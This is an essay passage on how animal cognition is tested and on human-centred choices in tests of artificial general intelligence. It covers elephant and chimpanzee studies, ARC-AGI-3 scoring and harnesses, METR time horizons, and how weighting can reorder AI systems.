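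*Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (Foerder, Galloway and colleagues, 2011) describes tests of three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington. The researchers put fruit outside the bars of the indoor enclosure and provided bamboo sticks. The elephants scratched themselves and hit the walls with the sticks, but never used them to reach for the fruit. The researchers then hung fruit from a cable in the yard, too high to reach, and gave the elephants something to stand on. Kandula, a seven-year-old male, had a plastic cube, and the two adult females had an aluminium tub of the same height.

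For six sessions Kandula got no fruit this way. In the seventh he rolled the cube under the fruit, put his front feet on it and pulled down the branch. The next day he used the cube nine times, including once to reach the blossoms of an overhanging tree. When the researchers hid it in a walled passage, he found it, and the following day he went straight back there. He used a tractor tyre when there was no cube, and a large ball when there was no tyre.

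Foerder and colleagues think the earlier tests failed because experimenters treated the trunk as a hand. An elephant also uses the tip of its trunk, which is about as sensitive as a human fingertip, to find food by smell and touch. When it holds a stick, the tip curls back and may close. So asking an elephant to reach for fruit with a stick is a little like asking a person to pick up food with a tool that covers their eyes.

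The explanation fits Kandula well, since he failed with sticks and succeeded with a cube. It fits the two females less well, because neither moved the tub in 28 sessions, although they showed interest in the fruit and had been trained to push large objects. Kandula's success shows that an elephant can solve such a problem, but one success is weak evidence of how many elephants can.

### Elephants and mirrors

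The mark test is a standard way to find out whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror. An experimenter marks a part of the animal's body that it can't see directly, then watches whether it uses the mirror to find and touch the mark. Two Asian elephants failed to recognise themselves in an earlier study, but their mirror was fairly small and well out of reach of their trunks.

Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, built a mirror 244 centimetres square that elephants at the Bronx Zoo could touch and sniff. Two of the three tried to climb the wall to look behind it. All three repeatedly moved their heads and trunks in front of it, and one pulled her ear towards it. The researchers then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head. They painted an invisible cross on the other side to check that the elephants were not responding to the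 smell or feel of the paint. One elephant, Happy, touched her head on or near the white cross 12 times and never near the invisible one, while the other two ignored both crosses.

Happy ignored the marks when the researchers painted them again later that week, and none of the three elephants touched them two months later. Plotnik and colleagues suggest that the elephants had lost interest, since elephants throw dust and mud over themselves and may not care about a little paint. This explanation is reasonable, but similar excuses could be made for almost any animal that fails the test.

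*Sociality and self-awareness in animals* considers the finding very uncertain because it depends on a single elephant. It also notes that the two elephants in the earlier study could use their mirror to find food. Luck alone may explain their failure. If one elephant in three passes the mark test, there is a 44 per cent chance that two picked at random will both fail, whatever the size of the mirror.

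A test that needs no mirror may be better for an animal that relies on smell and touch. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, asked elephants to stand on a mat, pick up a stick tied to it and pass the stick to a person. An elephant could do this only if it took its weight off the mat. The elephants stepped off significantly more often than in control trials where there was no need to. The task tests whether elephants understand that their body can get in the way, though it does not show that they recognise their own faces.

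The animals that have passed the mirror test fit poorly into a ranking of species from lower to higher. *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales* (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues, 2026) lists great apes, bottlenose dolphins, Asian elephants, magpies and, to some extent, a small fish called the cleaner wrasse, but no monkeys. In the paper's own study, one of four belugas passed one of a series of mark tests, so there is now much the same kind of evidence for belugas as for elephants.

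### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

An unfair test can also make humans look worse than they are. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu had beaten nine university students at a test of working memory, the ability to keep information in mind for a short time while using it. Ayumu had learned the order of the numerals from 1 to 9. In the test, five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared in random places on a touch screen and then turned into white squares. He had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had replaced, which someone guessing would manage once in 120 tries.

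The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, the last of which is too brief to move one's eyes around the screen. The students did worse as the time got shorter, but Ayumu did about equally well at all three durations, with roughly 79 per cent correct at the shortest. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. Ayumu's mother, Ai, scored below the students' average on the same test.

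The chimpanzee Ayumu had practised similar tasks for a long time, while the students had a single session of 50 trials. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Two students who trained in a later experiment did even better, scoring 93 and 97 per cent. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reports that Matsuzawa was not pleased, and that he held up the publication and said "Really, I cannot believe this." The broadcaster wondered why scientists would go to such trouble to beat a chimpanzee.

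A fair comparison has to give students as much practice as the chimpanzee Ayumu had, just as a fair test for an elephant has to suit its trunk. With practice, people did at least as well as Ayumu, so his score is not evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than humans. His performance is still remarkable, because the test used symbols that humans invented for their own use.

Researchers disagree about how chimpanzees' overall working memory compares with ours. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, estimate that a chimpanzee can hold two items, give or take one, and a human adult seven, give or take two. They compare chimpanzees to children of four or five. They review an experiment in which chimpanzees searched closed boxes for food and had to remember which they had already opened, and they think the results support their figure of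 two. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours* takes the opposite view in its title, but reports that chimpanzees, unlike humans, did not use search strategies to make the task easier.

The gap may depend partly on whether the comparison includes memory strategies. The psychologist Nelson Cowan, whom Read and colleagues mention, argues that people can attend to only about four items at once and reach seven by using memory tricks. A comparison of raw capacity might therefore exclude these tricks, but there is less reason to exclude them from a comparison of intelligence, because finding a good trick takes intelligence.

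### Apes and small children

A single task can favour one species by accident, which is a reason to use many. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Africa, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. None had seen the tasks before. The children could talk but were years away from school.

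The researchers compared two explanations for what is special about humans. If larger brains make humans better at everything, the children should have led by about the same amount in every kind of task. If humans have a special talent for learning from and communicating with others, the children should have led mainly in social tasks. The table shows the share of correct responses.

| Kind of task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
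|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' aims and attention | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did far better on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues take this as strong support for the idea that human children have a special set of social skills, which they use to learn what their group knows.

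The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, but their scores on some individual tasks differed widely. When given a single chance to use a stick to pull in a reward, about three quarters of the chimpanzees succeeded, but fewer than a quarter of the children did. The children did better on the other three tasks about causes, such as working out which container holds a reward from the noise it makes. Without the stick task, the children average 73 per cent on the nine remaining physical tasks and the chimpanzees 68. Herrmann and colleagues consider the possibility that humans are better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

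The size of the social gap also depends on how the tasks are weighted. The overall social score is the average of three kinds of social task, so learning by watching makes up a third of it, despite being a single task with three trials. If each of the six social tasks counts equally, the children lead by 72 per cent to 44. If learning by watching is left out, they lead by 69 to 50. No weighting would put the chimpanzees clearly ahead, since they did not significantly beat the children on any social task.

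A more basic worry is that humans designed and ran the tasks. The apes had to learn from another species, while the children could learn from their own, with a parent in the room. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using these social tasks had found no evidence that animals performed differently with humans than with their own kind. The apes were also bolder than the children with new people and objects, so shyness is unlikely to explain the apes' results. But the researchers admit that different tests could have given different results. They chose the social tasks partly because those skills matter for taking part in human culture.

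Whether dogs or chimpanzees rank as more intelligent depends on the choice of measure. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, probably because people have bred them to live with humans. If following a human's signals were the main measure of intelligence, dogs would rank above our closest relatives.

General intelligence, in the sense of being able to learn many domains, doesn't require humans to be better than other animals at everything. A child who is no better than a chimpanzee at judging quantities, but far better at learning from other people, can go on to learn algebra from a teacher. Some people take the study as evidence against general intelligence because it contradicts the idea that humans are better at everything.

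### The g factor in other animals

Finding a g factor in other species might suggest that intelligence isn't only a human invention. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017) and concluded that some other animals have general intelligence in this sense. Most of the evidence came from rodents and primates. In one of the best-known experiments, 56 mice took five learning tests, and a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in their scores.

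Burkart and her colleagues think that general ability exists alongside specialised skills rather than replacing them. In their account, some skills develop almost automatically, and evolution has fixed their content. Animals learn other skills and practise them until they become automatic. The two kinds of skill can look alike to an observer, so a skilled animal is not necessarily a good learner.

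In a 2020 meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different mental tests. The average was only 0.185. They called this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals and warned that the usual statistical methods can produce a misleading general factor.

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.185, the general factor accounts for 35 per cent of the variation, which sounds substantial and is close to the figure for the mice. But even if the five tests were completely unrelated, the largest factor would account for 20 per cent, because it always accounts for at least as much variation as a single test contributes, which here is a fifth of the total.

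Low correlations could also come from poor tests. Animals often get only a few trials on each task, and a distracted mouse may do badly whatever its abilities. Suppose mice take the same test twice and their scores correlate at only 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.185 between two such tests would then correspond to about 0.37 between the abilities behind them. So the evidence is compatible with either a weak or a moderate general factor in some species.

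Neither result would show which species is more intelligent, because g, the general factor, describes only differences within a group. A sick mouse may do badly at everything, so if some mice are sick and others healthy, scores on all the tests will correlate. Curing the sick mice would weaken the general factor, even though they would become better at learning.

In 2010, Herrmann's team examined individual differences among the same chimpanzees and children. Both species had a separate factor for spatial tasks. The chimpanzees had one further factor, and the children had two, one physical and one social. The children had tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and were far ahead on the social ones, but nobody could have worked that out from this pattern of factors.

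In 2011, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared 62 species of primates by counting published reports of inventions, learning from others, tool use, deception and getting food out of difficult places. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, even after the researchers allowed for how much each species had been studied. Species with higher combined scores across the five behaviours also tended to have larger brains and to do better in laboratory learning tests.

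Compared with a g factor within a species, this is much better evidence that some primates are more intelligent than others overall. It also fits the view that intelligence is a cluster of abilities with a common cause. But primatologists decided which behaviour was worth reporting as an invention or a deception, and they may notice such behaviour more easily in animals that behave like us. The laboratory results only partly address this worry, since humans designed those tests too.

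### Anthropofabulation

The philosopher Cameron Buckner introduced the term "anthropofabulation" in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013). The word combines anthropocentrism with confabulation, which means making up a false account of something and believing it. People commit anthropofabulation when they judge animals against an exaggerated picture of human thought, and so hold them to a standard that humans don't meet either.

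The elephant Kandula may have had real insight even though he had played with the cube before and had learned to stand on a tub for medical checks, because people who suddenly solve a problem also draw on what they already know. We would still call a woman clever for standing on a chair to change a light bulb, even though she had sat on chairs before. Foerder and colleagues mention experiments in which rats suddenly changed strategy once enough evidence had built up, which suggests that a sudden solution can have gradual causes. Human insight would be less mysterious than it feels if it also had gradual causes.

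Similarly, a sceptic may say that a chimpanzee that seems to know what another chimpanzee can see is only responding to the direction of the other's head. But people also rely on heads, eyes and faces to work out what others are thinking, because they can't observe each other's minds directly. Chimpanzees may still do less with these clues than humans do, but the sceptic has to show that.

The best way to avoid comparing animals with imagined humans is to test real humans. In Herrmann's study, children followed another person's gaze on only 45 per cent of trials, and chimpanzees on 22 per cent. If no child had taken the test, someone might well have called a chimpanzee's score of 45 per cent a failure.

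To avoid anthropofabulation, we should compare animals' performance with how people actually perform, including young children and students who have had no practice. This doesn't require us to think that animals are as clever as humans. The human advantage shrinks in some of these comparisons but not in others.

### Which human advantages remain

Claimed human advantages have held up worst in single feats. Sudden problem-solving with objects is not uniquely human, since chimpanzees and at least one elephant can do it. Children aged two and a half are no better than chimpanzees at judging quantities, and are worse at using a stick to pull in a reward. Self-recognition is harder to judge because much of the evidence outside the great apes comes from a few animals, but the claim that only humans and apes have it is no longer safe.

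Human adults do much more with quantities and tools than any ape does, but they have had years of teaching, so comparing a university student with a sanctuary chimpanzee measures education as well as ability. Comparing apes with very young children is a better way to find out what humans start with, though these children still grow up among people who talk to them and show them things.

Language is the clearest case of a human advantage that shrank but survived when researchers adapted the test. In the mid-twentieth century, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home and tried to teach her to speak. She learned about four words and could barely pronounce them. Chimpanzees have poor control over the sounds they make, so Allen and Beatrix Gardner instead taught another chimpanzee, Washoe, more than a hundred signs from American Sign Language.

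So chimpanzees could learn far more than Viki's failure had suggested. But Herbert Terrace, who led a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, concluded in 1979 that Nim's longer strings of signs were mostly repetition and imitation of his teachers, with no good evidence of grammar. Some researchers thought Terrace had trained Nim badly. Even so, no ape in any of these projects has come close to the language of an ordinary four-year-old, who can describe what happened yesterday and ask why.

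The human advantage in learning from others has also held up, and it matters more than most because cumulative culture depends on it. It is the largest gap in Herrmann's results, with humans scoring 86 per cent and chimpanzees 10. Chimpanzees might do better in a fairer test, such as one where they learned from familiar chimpanzees over weeks instead of from a human in three trials, but they would have to do much better to match humans.

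A critic can rightly reply that researchers looked for these advantages because they already knew humans had them. Nobody has put as much work into finding out what elephants can learn from each other by smell. But the critic claimed that humans do well on human tests because the tests suit human bodies and interests. Washoe could make the signs, and had people around her who used them every day. If her body had been the only obstacle, she should have learned to converse in sign as a child does.

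## Human reference points in definitions and tests of artificial general intelligence

When the Gardners taught Washoe signs instead of speech, they changed the format of a language test but kept the task. People who design tests of artificial general intelligence also have to choose a format, along with five other things, and they can use humans as the reference point for any of the six. The table shows how, for an imaginary test in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

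| Place | What the designers decide | In the coffee test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | What the system has to do | Make coffee, because people drink it |
| Weights | How much each task counts | Coffee counts as much as washing up |
| Pass mark | How good is good enough | As good as an average adult |
| Unit | What the score measures | Time taken, as a multiple of a person's |
| Assumed knowledge | What the system should know already | What a cup is, and that liquids spill |
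| Format | How the system receives the task and responds | Spoken English, with cupboards at human height |

A human pass mark is the least harmful choice, because moving it never changes which of two systems did better, while each of the other choices can. Designers can also remove humans from one of these choices and keep them in the others, so we learn little from calling a test human-centred until we know which choices depend on humans.

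### Chollet's argument for a human frame of reference

Some researchers deliberately use humans as a reference point. François Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that an anthropocentric frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

Chollet starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which he takes to mean that every mind is specialised to some degree. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. If we tested people on sprinting, marathons, swimming and sit-ups, their results would correlate, and we could calculate a physical g factor. But a very fit person still couldn't cope with every physical task, since nobody is fit enough to survive on the surface of Venus. Still, bodies that evolved for running on the savannah can also climb Everest and play basketball. Chollet thinks human minds can likewise do far more than they evolved for, but are still highly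 specialised.

One of his examples is a puzzle about a salesman who has to visit several towns. People are very good at finding a short route between a small number of towns on a map. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, which is always going to the farthest town next. People are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and hopeless in four.

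Chollet concludes that we can measure intelligence only over some range of tasks, which he calls a scope. He considers the value of one scope over another entirely subjective. He thinks researchers should use the tasks that matter to humans, because that is the only scope we can assess properly at present. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every mind on one absolute scale, but he doesn't deny that a very different kind of intelligence could exist or have value.

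The theorem shows that somebody has to choose a scope, but not that the scope has to be human. Psychologists already assess how well jays remember hidden food, for example, and few people have any use for that skill. Chollet needs a human scope because he aims to help researchers build human-like intelligence and see how close they are.

His definition of intelligence is less human-centred than his slogan. He defines it as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks within a given scope, allowing for how far those tasks differ from familiar ones. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Humans enter the definition only when someone specifies the scope. Someone could choose a scope suited to elephants and keep the rest of the definition, much as a vet and a doctor can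 use the same concept of poison for different animals. The formal version assumes a fixed universal computer, so it also faces the problem of choosing a reference machine.

The definition takes knowledge and experience into account because developers can increase a program's skill by giving it more of either. OpenAI's program Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training for the equivalent of 45,000 years. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet's measure would give Five little credit for its victories because the program needed so much practice.

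### The knowledge that ARC assumes

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds on average, and about 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025.

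Comparing a person with a machine on such puzzles is fair only if neither has a head start. Chollet therefore tries to limit the puzzles to what humans know from birth. He takes the list from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which has four parts:

- Objects hold together, go on existing when out of sight, and don't act on each other at a distance.
- Some objects are agents, which pursue goals.
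- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

The puzzles use no words, arrows or pictures of cats, because people have to learn about those. Chollet says that a machine with more built-in knowledge than the puzzles require shouldn't take the test, and that one with less is at a disadvantage.

Most of the knowledge that ARC puzzles assume is not a purely human reference point. Chollet notes that these assumptions are ancient and that many other species have them, especially other primates. They are also largely true, since objects do continue to exist when out of sight. The format of an ARC puzzle would be less fair to a chimpanzee than the knowledge it assumes, and both could be unfair to a mind from a world without solid objects. The list of assumptions is also provisional, because psychologists haven't settled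 what babies know, and Chollet wants the test to change as they find out more.

### Human players in ARC-AGI-3

Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released a third test in March 2026. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Players have to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

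Some of the rules for choosing games don't involve people. A player that moves at random must not solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries. Two games are probably too alike if a single program that solves both is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Other rules depend entirely on people. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps it only if at least two of them finish every level. Otherwise, the developer has to change it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games is true only because it removed or rewrote the ones they couldn't solve. It doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. The rule also excludes any game that a machine could learn but people could not. This suits the foundation's stated aim of measuring the remaining gap between AI and human-level AGI, but it means that machines can beat people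 on this test only by using fewer actions in games that people can finish.

Scores also depend on how many actions people took. For each level that a system completes, the foundation divides a typical human's number of actions by the system's and squares the result:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

If a person takes 10 actions on a level and a system takes 100, the system scores 1 per cent for that level. Later levels count for more, and the credit for beating people is capped.

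Changing the human counts can reverse the ranking of two systems, so the counts are not merely a unit like the foot, which can be changed without altering any ranking. Suppose that System A takes 10 actions on one level and 20 on another, and System B takes 20 and then 10. The table gives their average scores, ignoring the extra weight for later levels.

| Human actions on the two levels | System A | System B |
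|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 53% | 25% |
| 5 and 10 | 25% | 53% |

Both systems take 30 actions in every case. The system that did well where people were slow wins, so the human action counts act as weights.

The foundation changed its human baseline soon after the launch. In March, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25. By the April version of the paper, the baseline was roughly the median player among those who finished, and Opus led with 0.50 per cent to Gemini's 0.40. The reversal hardly matters when every score is below 1 per cent, and the new baseline may not have caused it, because the foundation had also changed the limit on credit for beating people.

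### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of harness

Scores soon rose above 1 per cent. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that links a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, these features preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

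| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. The foundation had expected people to need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

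Which of the two headline scores is right depends on what counts as a fair interface. A person playing these games remembers her reasoning from one move to the next, but a model using the Standard harness has only its notes. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest that an interface is fair if it neither adds nor hides information about the task. The Provider Adapter is fair by this criterion, because it lets a model keep its own reasoning, and that reasoning contains only what the model had already worked out about the games.

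A harness with advice about particular games would not be. In an early trial, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent on a variant of one public game without a harness, and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers had built for a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. Chollet makes a similar distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, but accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3.

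He was responding to a dispute in July about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had scored 7.8 per cent with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2. OpenAI then turned on two settings, one to keep the reasoning and one to condense old material, and Sol scored 38.3. Which model came first therefore depended on the settings, although OpenAI's comparison was not like for like, since Opus had played under the official conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the same objection to comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8.

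The Standard score is better for comparing one company's model with another's, but the Provider Adapter score is a better guide for comparing a model with people, because people use their memory in every game and the comparison should account for that.

The choice of unit matters as much as the format. The foundation counts only actions in the game, a choice it calls "opinionated", so a system loses no points however long it thinks before each key press. Astra beats the typical person on actions but costs far more. The foundation paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each game they finished. Even if only two players in ten finished a game, that would be about $69 per finished game. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize adds that most of a player's fee pays for their time and willingness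 to come, and that the electricity to match a brain's energy use would cost about 0.6 cents per session.

### Abilities borrowed from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI*, the 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, refers to humans in more places than ARC does. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities are organised. The ten abilities, which include mathematics, working memory, speed and long-term memory storage, count equally towards the AGI Score. To pass, a system must match a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60.

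Psychologists arrived at such lists from correlations between people's test scores, so the lists, like g, reflect only abilities in which people differ. Nobody can control eight arms independently, for example, so the lists omit that ability. Abilities that go together in people also may not go together in machines. Wide knowledge is good evidence that a person's long-term memory works, because people need that memory to acquire knowledge. But a language model can have wide knowledge from training and still be unable to store anything new.

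The equal weights are also a choice. A system with full marks for everything except storing long-term memories would score 90 per cent, even though it could never build on anything it learned after training. If general intelligence is the ability to learn, that would be a strange score for such a system. The separate scores are more informative than the total because they show which abilities the system lacks.

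### Economic value and working time

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Which tasks count depends on what people want, and the standard to beat is human performance. Examining a piece of work won't show whether anyone would pay for it, just as examining a plant won't show whether anyone considers it a weed.

The work that the definition counts as valuable also changes over time. If machines do some kind of work very cheaply, its price may fall so far that it makes up little of the economy. A system could then do more of the work that used to be valuable without doing a larger share of the work that is valuable now. Anyone who uses the definition therefore has to say which year's economy they mean.

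METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their abilities in human working time. It records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly software tasks, and then finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, which it calls the system's time horizon. A system with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself takes.

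The time horizon ranks tasks by difficulty according to how long they take people, and another species might rank them differently even if it measured time in the same hours. Suppose one system can do tasks that take people up to four hours and aliens up to one, while another can do tasks that take people up to one hour and aliens up to four. The first system has the longer horizon in human time, but the second has the longer horizon in alien time.

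The time a task takes a person can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Multiplying ten thousand pairs of ten-digit numbers would take a person weeks, but a cheap computer can do it in an instant. Nobody would say the computer therefore has a time horizon of several weeks, so the measure depends on choosing tasks for which human time is a sensible guide.

### Two systems that change places

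Published scores show how much the weights can matter. In October 2026, Google released test results for its Gemini 4 Argon, including a score on the Vals Index, which covers work such as finance, law and coding. According to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*, the index weights each field by that sector's share of the US economy. Argon scored 68.9 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 63.1. But ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か* reports that Astra won on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test, by 65.5 per cent to 55.0, and that these are Google's own figures, not an independent comparison.

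Suppose that we combine the two tests into a single score.

| Weight of Vals Index | Weight of FrontierSWE | Argon | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 66.1 | 63.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| 20% | 80% | 57.8 | 65.0 |

Argon comes first only if the Vals Index gets more than about 64 per cent of the weight. The ranking can therefore change even when both systems and their scores stay the same. The Vals Index also has weights inside it, so a version based on the economy of India or Norway could give different results even before we combined it with anything else.

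As with breadth of learning, a system that did better on both tests would come first whatever the weights, so reweighting can't produce every possible order. But the leading systems tend to beat one another at different things, so their order can depend on the weights.

### Measuring difficulty without people

Some researchers have tried to remove the human reference point. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo object to giving machines IQ tests partly because psychologists judge an IQ question's difficulty by how well people do on it. They prefer to calculate difficulty from the task itself. An earlier test by Hernández-Orallo, the C-test, uses series of letters that resemble IQ questions, but gives each a complexity value based on the program needed to produce it, so the value doesn't depend on how well people do.

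They also argue that a test for all kinds of subject should look for the conditions that suit each one. Stephen Hawking's speech was extremely slow, so an examiner who gave him only the normal time to answer would have badly underrated him. A universal test therefore has to use different speeds and interfaces and take the best result. By this rule, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 would be 99.9 per cent.

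People are still involved in a universal test, because they choose the class of tasks and the reference machine that fixes the complexity values. They could try endless interfaces, so a poor result may always mean that they haven't found the right one. This is Macphail's problem with goldfish again, though a calculated scale of difficulty at least removes the need to ask how people would have done.

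Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, apply a similar idea to the questions in existing AI tests. They rate how much each question demands of various abilities and kinds of knowledge. They can then describe a system by the level of each demand it can handle, instead of by its average score. Adding a thousand easy questions to a test would raise the average, but the levels should stay about the same.

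This deals with one of the worst problems with averages. But people wrote the scales, and the scales for knowledge follow familiar divisions of human learning, such as natural and social science. A language model trained largely on human writing then used the scales to rate questions from tests that people had designed for their own reasons. There is no scale for a demand that people never thought of, such as telling one elephant from another by smell.

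In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) tried to turn Chollet's definition into a computable score, the g-index. A system is given a task and must write a program to do it. The researchers estimate how new the task is by comparing the task's program with those the system saw in training. Novelty therefore depends on the system's own history, as it should in a fair test of learning. But the tasks are written in English, and many are office tasks, such as searching the web and saving the results to a file. A system scores well if its program is structured like a reference program, so an equally good but unexpected solution could lose marks. The researchers restrict the programming language to make this less likely.

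### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that researchers stop trying to measure intelligence in AI systems and measure generality instead. They separate three assumptions behind tests of intelligence: that a system should do well at many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks is the right one, and that a real property called intelligence explains success. They think only the first is needed, and define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

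generality = average of f(t), with each task t weighted by how likely it is under Q

Here f(t) is how well the model does at task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q is the distribution.

In one illustration, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and her robot fails at polo. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three games and can't find one that fits. The third designs for all three games and succeeds. But she also needed to know which games were on the list, and people invented all of them for human bodies. If the list had included catching fish underwater, her robot might have failed as well.

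So the human reference point is now in Q. If Q gave every possible problem the same weight, all models would be equally general, by the no-free-lunch theorem. Dhar and colleagues say that an evaluator needs only a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but the sample has to be representative of some larger set. They seem to have in mind the work people want language models to do. They criticise ARC partly because models that do well on it don't necessarily do well on LMArena, a test based on which answers people prefer.

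They also give a second measure, which Hernández-Orallo and others had proposed in 2021. It starts with the tasks in order of difficulty, h, and a curve, ψ(h), that shows how often a model succeeds at each level. The spread of the curve is S, where

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

and h̄ is the average difficulty of the model's successes. Generality is then 1/S. A model that succeeds at all the easier tasks and fails at all the harder ones has a smaller spread than one with the same number of successes scattered among easy and hard tasks. This captures something that an average misses, since two models can have the same average although one fails at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest.

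On its own, however, the formula favours weak models. A model that succeeds at everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond comes out eight times as general as one that succeeds at everything up to difficulty 8. The formula is useful only alongside a measure of how difficult a task the model can manage. It also needs a scale of difficulty. Dhar and colleagues link difficulty to the resources needed to solve a task, which depend on who or what is solving it.

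### Whether a measure needs to be neutral

All of these measures involve human choices, but that matters only for some purposes. Forecasting how AI will affect human work requires a measure that refers to human work. A manager deciding whether to give an AI a job that takes her staff a day would learn more from a time horizon than from a universal intelligence score, even if the score were easy to calculate, because the time horizon is measured in human hours.

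A measure is useful if it predicts what its users want to know, and a human reference point doesn't guarantee that. ARC-AGI-3 compares systems with people throughout, but it counts actions, while an employer would care more about the cost of $342 per game. A time horizon based on software tasks may not predict performance in nursing well. A 50% chance of success may be enough for a task whose result is easy to check, but far too low for one where a mistake could kill someone.

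These measures give little support to either critics or defenders of general intelligence. OpenAI's definition is human-centred because it is meant for planning around human jobs, just as a doctor's list of poisons is bound to be about people. That shows nothing about whether minds differ in how broadly they can learn. Human success on a test is also no evidence that people are general if the designers kept only tasks that people can do and set the pass mark at human performance.

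## Mistakes in judging machines by human performance

A test score records what a system did on one occasion, which may differ from what it can do. A student can pass an exam without understanding the subject by copying her neighbour's answers, or fail despite understanding it because she panics. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on the test, from competence, which is the ability behind it. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for language in 1965.

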